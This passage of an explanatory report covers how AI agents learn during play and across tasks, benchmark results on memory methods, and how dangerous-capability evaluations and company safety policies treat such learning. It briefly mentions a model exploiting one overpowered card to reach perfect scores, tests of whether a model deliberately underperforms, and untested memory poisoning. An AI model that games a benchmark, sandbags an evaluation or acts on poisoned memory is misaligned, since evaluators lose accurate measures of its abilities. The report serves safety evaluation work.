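Some of the progress came from discovering how to exploit one very powerful card, which let a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting this card, according to an October update summarised in *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page on one of the benchmark's researchers. The best human participant had also exploited the card, and earlier models had used it, but not to its full potential.

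The researchers banned the card in September because they wanted to measure general skill at the game, not whether a model could find one trick. They tested several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference, so older scores should still be comparable.

The ban makes sense for a benchmark, but the discovery matters for assessing risk. Nobody can ban the equivalent of that card in a real computer network, and a model that finds such a shortcut may suddenly do far better than its earlier results suggested. We can't tell from the high scores alone whether Astra found the shortcut through practice or spotted it when it read the card. Only practice would count as learning from experience, but either could make a deployed agent more dangerous.

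### Memory settings and the outside audit

Compaction affects scores here too. In August, Epoch AI compared runs that compacted the context at 250,000 tokens with runs that did so when it was about 90% full. Early compaction raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing of compaction can therefore matter as much as practice, from which most leading models had gained two or three objectives by October.

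Epoch AI also paid an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the first version of the benchmark. The auditors praised the design of the game tasks but thought that "under-eliciting" weakened the test, meaning that the evaluators did too little to bring out the models' best performance. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy.

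Their recommendations, and Epoch AI's replies, were as follows:

| Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Test agents without notes or compaction | Partly adopted, through the two-playthrough comparison |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the skill |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because the extra ones added little |
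| Warn agents before compaction and time it to suit the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the skill |
| Use one compaction method for all models | Declined, because customers would use each provider's own method |

The two-playthrough comparison cannot separate the effects of notes and compaction, because agents still use both. The researchers say removing both would make the game impractical. They also acknowledge that the benchmark probably does not measure the most that models can learn.

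These choices suit someone who wants to know how models perform as sold, but a safety assessor needs to know what a determined user could achieve. Such a user could easily add an instruction to tidy the notes after every game, so the learning scores are better treated as a lower bound.

### How new, how general and how independent

ARC-AGI-3 provides strong evidence that agents can learn rules they did not already know. The scored games are private and come with no explanation, and random play should almost never solve a level beyond the easy opening ones. An agent that completes such a game in few moves must have worked out at least part of it while playing. But the games are deliberately built from familiar concepts, so the agent learns how a particular container or patrol behaves rather than what an object is. EBR-bench has a different strength, because its two-playthrough run directly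 measures what the agent could do without practice.

Evidence of generality is more limited. Later levels of an ARC-AGI-3 game combine what the player learned in earlier ones, so success on them requires some transfer. But all the games share one format, and ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. EBR-bench repeats the same five days of one game. An agent could improve by learning where the rewards are in that part of the campaign, which would not help it later in the same campaign. Testing whether the agent's notes help on later days would show how much of what it learned applies to the whole game.

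Both tests require much more autonomy than the experiments with labelled examples or supplied documents, because the agent decides what to try and its choices determine what evidence it gets. In ARC-AGI-3 it must also infer what counts as winning, and in EBR-bench it must discover which objectives score points. But people still chose the games, told the agent to win and, in EBR-bench, set aside time for practice, so neither test shows whether an agent given ordinary work would notice that it lacked a skill and decide to practise.

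Mistakes also do little harm in both benchmarks. An ARC-AGI-3 player can undo moves, and an EBR-bench agent has eight playthroughs that do not count. The results therefore apply best to real tasks that an agent can retry safely. They apply better to an attacker who can copy a piece of software and experiment on it in private than to one whose first error would trigger an alarm.

### Whether training on similar games explains the rise

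A sceptic could argue that developers trained their models on many similar games rather than making them better learners. This appears to have happened with ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or which number stood for which colour. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that such puzzles were well represented in the model's training. Developers can also have a model write and solve millions of puzzles in the same style, then train it on the solutions that a program confirms.

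Preparation can also achieve a lot on the newer games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, in which people build systems for the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the changes to Astra's harness "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement doesn't cover the games the model may have seen in training.

A model trained on similar games may still learn during play. Training on thousands of invented games could teach it a general method of exploring a game and testing theories about it, much as training on varied regression problems taught small transformers to fit new rules. If the method is narrow, the model should do well on games like those in its training and badly on others.

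The evidence so far suggests that at least some of the learning is real. If Astra had already known the solutions, removing its earlier reasoning would have lowered its score only slightly, but its best score fell from 99.9% to 62.7%. In EBR-bench, prior training on card games should raise an agent's score in both the short and the long test, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that advantage. However, the possible gain is capped, so a model that achieves 19 objectives with two playthroughs can gain only two more, no matter how well it learns.

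Progress on a third game is harder to interpret. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that within months, leading models went from barely winning that card game to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest. This makes it less likely that progress on ARC-AGI-3 has an explanation specific to that benchmark. But Slay the Spire is a popular game with many published guides, and models could be winning more because they play better from the start rather than because they learn more as they play.

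Better evidence would come from controlling what an agent experiences. Researchers could start one copy of a model on the fifth level of a game and have another copy play the first four levels before reaching it. If the second copy needed far fewer actions on the fifth level, it must have learned something from the first four. Researchers could also change a rule halfway through a game. A model following habits from training would tend to repeat moves that no longer worked, while a good learner would revise its theory after a few failures.

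To test how far the ability extends, which neither experiment would show, a developer could train two copies of a model, only one of them on invented games, and compare how quickly they learn to use an unfamiliar program or laboratory instrument. If the game-trained copy also learned these faster, its training would have taught it something general about learning. If it was faster only at games, the ARC-AGI-3 scores would be a poor guide to other kinds of work.

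Even that second result would not be very reassuring about computer security. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that companies already pay for training environments in which models practise programming and receive exact feedback. If fast learning in a field comes from practice on many similar tasks, developers are already giving models that practice in software.

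## Keeping what was learned from one task to the next

When an agent finishes a game or a piece of work, its software normally clears the context, and whatever the agent worked out is gone. To use any of it again, the agent or its software has to store it somewhere. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of agents on professional work, describes the options in one equation. An agent has weights $\theta$ and a stored state $s$, which is everything its harness keeps outside the weights. A learning procedure $U$ uses new experience $e$ to update one or both:

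$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

If the weights stay fixed, only $s$ can change.

### Ways to store experience

Most systems use one or more of these methods:

| Method | What the system stores | Who writes it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every earlier prompt, action and result | Nobody, since software just adds to it | It becomes long and expensive to read |
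| Notes | A short text of lessons and facts | The model | The notes leave out something important or keep an early mistake |
| Retrieved memories | Many short items, from which software fetches those that seem relevant | A program that extracts them from past work | The software does not fetch the item the model needs |
| Skill files | Instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with small programs | A person or a model | The file lacks a crucial step, or the agent ignores it |
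| Compressed context | A summary, or a small trained add-on that replaces a long text | A model or a training program | Compression loses details |
| Weight updates | Changes to the model itself | A training algorithm | New training damages older skills or knowledge |

*CLIN* (2023) describes an agent whose underlying model stayed fixed while it updated a written memory after each attempt at tasks in a simulated science laboratory. The memory raised the agent's first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.

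Keeping the full history is the simplest method, because nobody has to decide what to keep. But the model has to read all of it again for each new task. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that if every task adds to the context, the context grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total reading can grow with the square of that number. Suppose each task adds 1,000 tokens. Over 100 tasks, the model reads about 5 million tokens of old material. Over 1,000 tasks, it reads about 500 million, and by the end the history is a million tokens long, which is more than many context windows can hold. Most of that history may be irrelevant to the current task.

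The other methods keep the context short by leaving information out, and any of them may leave out information that the agent needs later. For instance, the agents that Epoch AI tested on its board game could keep notes, but at first they showed very little sign of learning from repeated play.

### Continual Learning Bench

To find out whether stored experience helps, researchers need to compare the same system with and without it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on six tasks, each a series of 12 to 120 problems. The problems in a task share some hidden structure that a model could not know from pretraining but can discover while working through them.

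In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The designers gave the columns obscure names and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it earns more for a correct answer when it uses fewer of them. An agent that remembers the column names needs fewer queries. After question 20, some of the tables change, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer correct.

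Each system takes every task in two ways. In the stateful run, it keeps whatever it stored from earlier problems. In the stateless run, it starts each problem from scratch. The difference between the two scores is the learning gain, which Asawa and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{stateful score} - \text{stateless score}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{stateless score}}$$

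For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 8.2 out of 40 on the database task without memory and 22.1 with it. It gained 13.9 of a possible 31.8 points, a normalised gain of about 44%. A system that starts with a high score has less to gain, and dividing by the possible gain corrects for this.

These are some of the averages over all six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals:

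| What the system kept | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| History with compaction (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| A "playbook" of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
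| Notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than systems designed to manage memory. The table supports this for notes and for ACE, which was also the most expensive system, but not for Mem0, which extracts memories and fetches the ten most relevant at each step. With the same model, Mem0 gained as much as the full history.

By late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page listed the same 12 systems with revised figures. Full history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tied for the highest gain at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a larger gain than full history (22.4% versus 18.9%), and the gain from notes had doubled to 15.6%. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the original results suggested.

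The full history again did better in a later experiment. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gained 19.1% with its full history and 10.3% with Mem0. The whole advantage came from two of the six tasks, the database task and one about tracking radio transmitters. Both depend on exact details, such as column names and frequencies, which a program that extracts memories could easily drop.

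Even with one model, the best method varied from task to task. At forecasting furniture sales, taking notes raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12, the largest gain of any system on that task. In poker, the same system won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands without its notes but only 115 with them. Asawa and colleagues ran each test without memory only once, so luck may explain part of this drop. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a router that picks a memory system before each problem, instead of using one system for all of them.

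Researchers also disagree about whether the full history would keep its lead over a longer period. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) argues that the lead "does not survive a long transcript", because the history that stores the useful facts also raises the cost of every question. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their series are shorter than many real deployments.

### How stored experience misleads

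Memory can make an agent perform worse. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York and forecast sales of 228 for 2039. A round later it decided it had underestimated demand and raised the forecast for the same year to 499. It overreacted to the latest feedback and gave too little weight to the long-run trend it had seen.

An agent can also have the right information and fail to use it. In another task, agents had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of clinical studies that each measured different things. At the fifteenth study, one agent decided that 28 of the groups did not apply to the current data and gave them all the same estimate, even though earlier studies had contained evidence about the characteristics that defined those groups.

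Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts to separate remembering from adapting. The first is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the system has only its older experience to draw on. The second is the gain on the problems that follow, when it has had feedback on the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change. Most of its benefit came from repeated practice under the same conditions, and it lost some of what it had learned when the conditions changed.

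Lessons from one kind of task can also interfere with another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, tested an agent that repaired several types of faulty code. Its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it looked up only the lessons from the same type of task instead of all its lessons. In 27 further comparisons with the tasks in random order, the agent with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than one with a shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory. The agent with a shared memory therefore scored 0.008 lower than the one that never updated its memory.

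How much memory helps depends on how related the tasks are. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) compared two kinds of task series. In one, later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, and in the other, there was no such guarantee. It tested memories made of past interactions, insights and skills on coding, research and language tasks. On the series without that guarantee, memory often helped little and sometimes lowered performance, and good memory designs were hard to tell from bad ones. The differences between designs were much clearer on the series built for reuse. A weak result on unrelated tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent cannot carry a skill over, since the earlier tasks may have involved no skill that the later ones needed.

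### Faster starts, similar results

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on machine-learning research. Each agent worked through series of three to five related tasks, such as building programs to forecast electricity use, and usually had 30 minutes per task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code between tasks, while another started each task with a clean workspace. Scores ran from 0 to 100.

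A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led by an average of 24 points. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. The effect on the final result varied by model:

| Model | Final score without experience | Change with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 |

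Experience mainly helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. It did not make them better at improving that solution afterwards. The strongest models had the least to gain in final quality, because they could already find a good solution from scratch in half an hour. Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs for each series, so small differences between models mean little.

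In another experiment, the agents could pass on only short written cards that recorded what they had tried, what they had found and when it applied. Cards from related tasks gave three of the four models a better first solution than cards from an unrelated series, but slowed those three models' progress overall. They did not reliably improve the final result. Notes on the right document had mattered much more in the Ctx2Skill experiments, where the test questions were directly about that document. In the research tasks, a past lesson was only a suggestion, and some agents followed it too closely. One set of very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

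A faster start could matter for safety even if the final result is the same. An attacker who has 20 minutes before someone notices would benefit a great deal from an agent that saves nine minutes.

### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

None of these experiments changed the model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, including some that change the weights, on Qwen3-8B, a small open model with eight billion weights. The model learned three unrelated skills in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and answering biology questions. The researchers tested it on all three throughout.

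GEPA and ACE rewrite a prompt or a playbook and pass it on to the next stage, without changing the model's weights. GEPA learned fastest, improving performance on the finance questions by almost 40%. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when it moved on to biology. ACE showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

The most successful method, SDFT, changes the weights by self-distillation. It trains the model on the new task while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version, which limits how much the training can disturb older skills. It was the only method that finished with all three skills at or above their starting level. Two methods that compress context, Cartridges and In-Place TTT, forgot less than the prompt-based methods but also learned little. In-Place TTT resets its changes after every input, so it could not have carried a skill from one task to the next.

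The methods ranked differently when the task was to update facts. The researchers trained the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, then tested it on those facts and on others that had stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the changed facts best, reaching 0.24, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Among the methods that updated the weights, only GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, learned changed facts without a matching loss elsewhere. GRPO did badly on a third test, predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was mostly noise.

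The results show that a system can lose skills learned through weight updates and can keep skills stored as text. GEPA lost its finance gains partly because the experiment carried a single prompt forward and kept editing it. The software could have saved the finance prompt and reloaded it for finance questions, much as Cheng and colleagues kept separate memories for separate kinds of repair. A developer can save old weights too, but a prompt is far smaller, and a user can restore it without retraining.

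Prompt-based learning also did better when the tasks were similar. On connected steps in an email program, an ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The three-skill comparison is limited evidence about leading systems because it used one small model with reasoning switched off. A larger model might be better at recognizing which stored lessons apply.

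### Whether agents can write their own skill files

A skill file is a more deliberate kind of memory. It describes when to use a procedure, what steps to follow and what the agent needs to know. Several agent platforms now use the format, and people share skill files online.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, tested whether models can write useful skill files for themselves. They chose 20 kinds of task, such as filling in court forms and checking software for known weaknesses, and made 100 versions of them in total. A model wrote its files from the instructions and one version of a task, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used them on all the versions. Six models wrote files in four ways, with these average results:

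| Skill files | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Written in one go | 30.4% |
| Revised after the model's own attempt | 31.1% |
| Revised with a teacher's help | 27.5% |
| Written through a structured process | 27.3% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

Models can write files that help, but on average these close only about a third of the gap to files written by people. The best combination, Sonnet 4.6 writing its files in one go, reached 38.8%, closing about 45% of the gap. The comparison somewhat favours the human files, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent had solved at least once with a human file.

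The model-written files worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the version the model had seen, so the models had not just recorded the answer to one example. The main problem was that their files left out essential steps. The files also consisted almost entirely of written instructions, while about a third of the human-written files included programs the agent could run. Sometimes the agent did not open a file at all.

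In a longer test on office tasks, repeated self-revision first raised accuracy and then lowered it sharply, while revision with a teacher kept improving the files through the fourth round. The teacher based its hints on the human-written files, so its results do not show how an agent would do without expert help. An agent at work gets some outside feedback, such as error messages and failed tests, which it might use in place of a teacher. The test also used only Sonnet 4.6, and the averages over all six models are less favourable to the teacher.

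A file written by one model can help another. Files that Gemini 3 Flash wrote through the structured process raised Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 10.2% to 38.5%. Sonnet 4.6 did the final work itself, without being retrained.

### Which part of the system has the skill

Like the parcel-sorting model with its saved examples, a fixed model with an editable memory passes the test for persistence only if the test covers the memory as well as the weights. In both Continual Learning Bench and the skill-file experiments, agents often did better when they could load stored material. These results are weaker evidence of retention over months, because most of the tests involved tens of tasks and the stored lessons sometimes became outdated or interfered with each other.

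When a model can do a task only with a stored file, the skill is best attributed to the whole system of model, harness and stored material. The file does nothing until a capable model reads it, and the result depends on which model that is. *SCLATE* (2026), which introduces software for testing agents over days or weeks, reports that models differ widely in how well they use the same harness and memory.

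The harness can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. *Continual Learning Exam* tested six models with fixed weights in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that built on one another. With one chance to revise failed work, the models completed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. This doesn't show how much of the difference came from memory, because the harnesses differ in other ways and the study didn't include runs with memory reset before each task.

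Attributing the skill to the system also shows where someone could remove it. An operator can read, correct or delete a skill file, which is much harder to do with a skill that training has spread across billions of weights. But an agent or a user can copy the file to thousands of other agents in seconds. Qin and colleagues add that misleading or malicious material could enter an agent's memory during one task and affect its behaviour in later ones, although they did not test this.

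## What dangerous-capability evaluations should measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a power station's computers. Some skills depend on a model's harness and stored notes as well as the model itself, so a test of the model alone can miss them. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much a model may read, try and remember before they score it.

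### From a threat to a decision

One detailed public description of the procedure comes from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of voluntary rules that developers can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a small criminal group could use a new model to attack the control software of water plants. They might proceed as follows:

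1. They write a scenario that specifies who the attackers are, what they can afford and which steps they would hand to the model.
2. They build harmless stand-ins for the hardest of those steps, such as 400 isolated copies of control programs with planted flaws.
3. They try to bring out the model's best performance with tools, prompts, computing time and sometimes further training. Evaluators call this elicitation.
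4. They score the model, usually by the share of tasks it solves.
5. They compare the score with a threshold chosen in advance, leaving a safety margin for whatever the test may have missed.
6. They release the model if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise they add safeguards or restrict access, and assess it again.

A threshold is a judgement about when to act. If a model solves 40% of the tasks, that does not mean 40% of real attacks would succeed with its help, because a real attack has other steps and the planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The Code lets developers set the level but requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. Developers must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour.

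The score is then one piece of evidence in a longer argument. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) analyses the danger from misaligned models by starting with a threat model, making a series of explicit claims, and ending with limitations and an overall assessment.

### Where learning enters the test

In-context learning enters mainly through elicitation, where evaluators make at least five choices that affect it:

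| Material | What the evaluators choose | What a restrictive choice can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | How many solved tasks go into the prompt | Skills that appear only after demonstrations |
| Documents | Whether the model gets manuals or a search tool | Tasks for which the weights lack the facts |
| Tools | Whether the model can run code and see the result | Learning from feedback |
| Attempts | How often the model may try, and whether it sees why it failed | Improvement through practice |
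| Memory | What the harness keeps between attempts | Lessons that vanish when the context is cleared |

Any of these can change an evaluation's conclusion. For instance, the choice of harness alone greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The Code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" what a model can do, so that a test measures the full range of capabilities it can likely attain. This is broader than the way people often think of elicitation, as uncovering an ability the model already has, which would make letting a model practise a form of teaching. Ten attempts with notes fit the Code's definition whether the model learned something new or only recognised a familiar task. The broader definition is sensible for threats from malicious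 users, since an attacker gets the same help either way.

Extra attempts can raise a score without any learning, however. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% in five tries and 65% in ten. A model could therefore exceed a 40% threshold through repetition alone. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the rise is usually smaller. If the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 10% however often it tries.

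Developers already report some results of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' practices with the Code, found flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Counting a success in any of five attempts fairly measures the danger when attackers can retry in private and tell when they have succeeded, but it measures learning only if the model carries information from one attempt to the next.

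### One model, three verdicts

Suppose the evaluators in the water-plant example set the threshold at 40% of tasks solved, with one scored attempt per task. They run three versions of the test on the same model. The numbers are invented.

| Version | What the model gets | Score | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | A description of the task and basic tools | 10% | Yes |
| Documents | The same, plus good manuals for the software | 25% | Yes |
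| Practice | The same, plus notes from ten attempts at similar tasks | 45% | No |

In the practice version, the ten attempts use separate programs, and the evaluators freeze the notes before scoring. This prevents the model from raising its score by remembering answers or retrying scored tasks.

The learning gain is 35 percentage points, 15 from the documents and 20 from practice. The model could have gained at most 90 points, so the normalised gain is 35/90, or 39%. If the evaluators had run only the versions without practice, they would have released the model under ordinary safeguards.

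The decision should depend on the 45%, not on the size of the gain. A model that improves from 0% to 35% is still below the threshold, even though a much smaller gain, from 38% to 42%, would cross it. The gain is still useful to measure because a large one is a sign that first-attempt scores will be a poor guide to what the model does in use. What produced the gain also suggests which safeguards might help. Here, a version of the product that keeps no notes between sessions would make the attack harder, although a user could save the notes and paste them back in.

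A safety margin is an alternative to testing practice directly, and it takes less work. Samwald and colleagues require the margin to account for under-elicitation and for later improvements in capability. To catch this model, the margin would have to be 15 points with the document test and 30 with the first-attempt test, but evaluators can't know these figures without running the practice test. A 30-point margin would also wrongly flag a model that scores 10% at first and reaches only 12% with practice.

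The score is also subject to sampling error. With 400 tasks, a score of 45% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 50%, so the model is probably above the threshold. With 100 tasks, the interval would be about 35% to 55%, and evaluators would be much less confident. Ten practice attempts also form a single learning history, in which one lucky discovery can shape all the notes. Repeating the ten attempts from scratch several times would show whether the model usually reaches 45% or did so only once.

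### Learning ability in EU law

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act includes a model's ability to learn among the factors the European Commission must consider when deciding whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It lists "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" alongside the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, its autonomy, the tools it has access to, its size, its training data and its number of users.

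The wording of Annex XIII to the EU AI Act affects which models face stricter duties but doesn't prescribe how to test them. Article 51 classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation, or if the Commission designates it using the annex's criteria. The Commission could therefore cite fast learning as a reason to designate a model trained with less computation than that threshold. The annex doesn't specify whether "learn" means learning from a prompt or through fine-tuning, which would require different tests.

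The Code goes further by listing "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" as a potential source of systemic risk, separately from autonomy and tool use. Its elicitation rules require evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the malicious users in their scenario and the way people are expected to use the model, including equivalent tools and surrounding software. The natural reading is that a test should include ten attempts with notes if malicious users could easily run them, and a memory if the product comes with one.

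That reading is open to dispute, because the Code gives only examples of elicitation methods: fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting computing time, rate limits, and surrounding software and tools. It does not set a number of practice attempts or require a comparison with and without memory. A developer could plausibly claim to have followed it after a test in which every task began with an empty context.

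Another provision could exempt a fast-learning model from some testing. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to one that has already passed if it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks and has no known differences that could materially increase the risk. Suppose both models score 10% at first attempt, but practice raises the new one to 45% and the old one to only 15%. The benchmarks would not distinguish them. The difference in learning ability should rule out the exemption, but only if someone has measured it.

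The Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Enforcement, which can include requests for information and model recalls, starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

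METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published framework text based on the Code. The text calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, safety margins, and specific points during development and deployment that trigger lighter or full evaluations. Evaluating models during deployment matters for learning because a model that has just finished training has had no chance to build up a memory.

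### What the leading companies test

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July defines its weapons thresholds by what people could achieve with a model. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of scarce world-leading specialists to develop new ones. A footnote describes such a team as having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and focuses on teams that would be realistic for real-world attackers.

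Thresholds of this kind implicitly cover learning, since a realistic team would give the model documents and let it retry. But the policy doesn't define a test procedure for them. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds and the rules for Risk Reports also don't specify how much practice or memory to allow.

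OpenAI's description of its most serious cybersecurity finding also covers more than the weights. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold of its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to do so. This meant that "with the right tools and access" Astra could find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without human direction at every stage. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach this level. It changed its judgement after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. A single round of tests can leave a model's status uncertain even when the company is testing for the right capability.

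Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework.

Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Google has added tracked tiers, which give earlier warning, below its red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A lower tier would be useful for a model like the one in the invented case, which scores 25% before practice and could cross the red line after it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses Gemini 4 Argon against both the tiers and the red lines. It also covers elicitation, independent external testing and whether the model might deliberately underperform.

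The provisions differ most in what happens after release:

| Source | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Elicitation that matches realistic attackers and expected use | Monitoring, access for outside evaluators, and a new assessment after material changes |
| Anthropic | Thresholds defined by what realistic teams could do with the model | Risk Reports every three to six months |
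| OpenAI | Astra judged by what it could do with the right tools and access | Protection against misuse and misalignment |
| Google | Comparison with red lines and lower tiers, with external testing | Monitoring and enforcement against accounts |

The entries for OpenAI and Google in the last column are mainly safeguards, which may detect or stop harmful use but do not measure what a model has become able to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organises the company's precautions around research, internal deployment and external deployment, so a released model that gains a larger memory stays in the same stage. Anthropic can consider new evidence about learning in its regular reports, and the Code comes closest to requiring a fresh test. None of these provisions calls for measuring the same system with and without what it has learned in use, so they all mainly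 assess a model with fixed weights in an environment the evaluators build.

### How large a learning budget to allow

An evaluator who accepts that practice belongs in the test still has to decide how much to allow. One objection is that, with enough help and practice, every capable model will look dangerous. Given a library of technical papers, a team of experts and a thousand attempts, an ordinary model might score above 40% on many tasks. The result would reflect the evaluators' effort more than the model's danger, and the threshold would no longer distinguish one model from another. False alarms would also delay useful products and use up safety staff's time.

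The best reply is that the budget should match what a realistic user could spend. If $S(B)$ is the score after learning with budget $B$, $T$ is the threshold and $m$ is the safety margin, the evaluators should act when

$$S(B_{\text{user}}) \geq T - m$$

Suppose each practice attempt in the water-plant example costs €50. Ten attempts then cost €500, which almost any criminal group could afford, so the 45% is the relevant score. If each attempt instead required €50,000 of specialised equipment, ten would cost €500,000, and the 45% score would matter for a well-funded organisation but not for a lone amateur.

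The number of practice attempts an attacker can realistically make depends on access to the target as well as money. Attackers who can buy a copy of the control software can rehearse on it for weeks, while those who can reach only the real plant may set off an alarm with their first mistake. Ten practice attempts are therefore realistic for the first group but not the second, even if both have the same funds.

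Evaluators can specify an attacker's resources, as existing documents already do. Anthropic's policy describes two levels of skill, and the Code's glossary describes an outside threat comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. That definition is meant for protecting model weights from theft, so evaluators should not simply copy it into a misuse test, but it is specific enough to convert into numbers of staff, attempts and tokens.

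Evaluators who match the attackers' budget may still have too little time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of appropriate time for most evaluations, far less than the several months that its hypothetical thieves have. Extra computers can't fully close the gap, because each practice attempt builds on the notes from the last. If an attempt takes two working days, evaluators can make ten in sequence in 20 days, whereas thieves with three months could make about thirty. Evaluators could plot the score after two, five and ten attempts. They would need a larger margin if the score were still rising at ten, while a plateau would suggest that more practice would add little.

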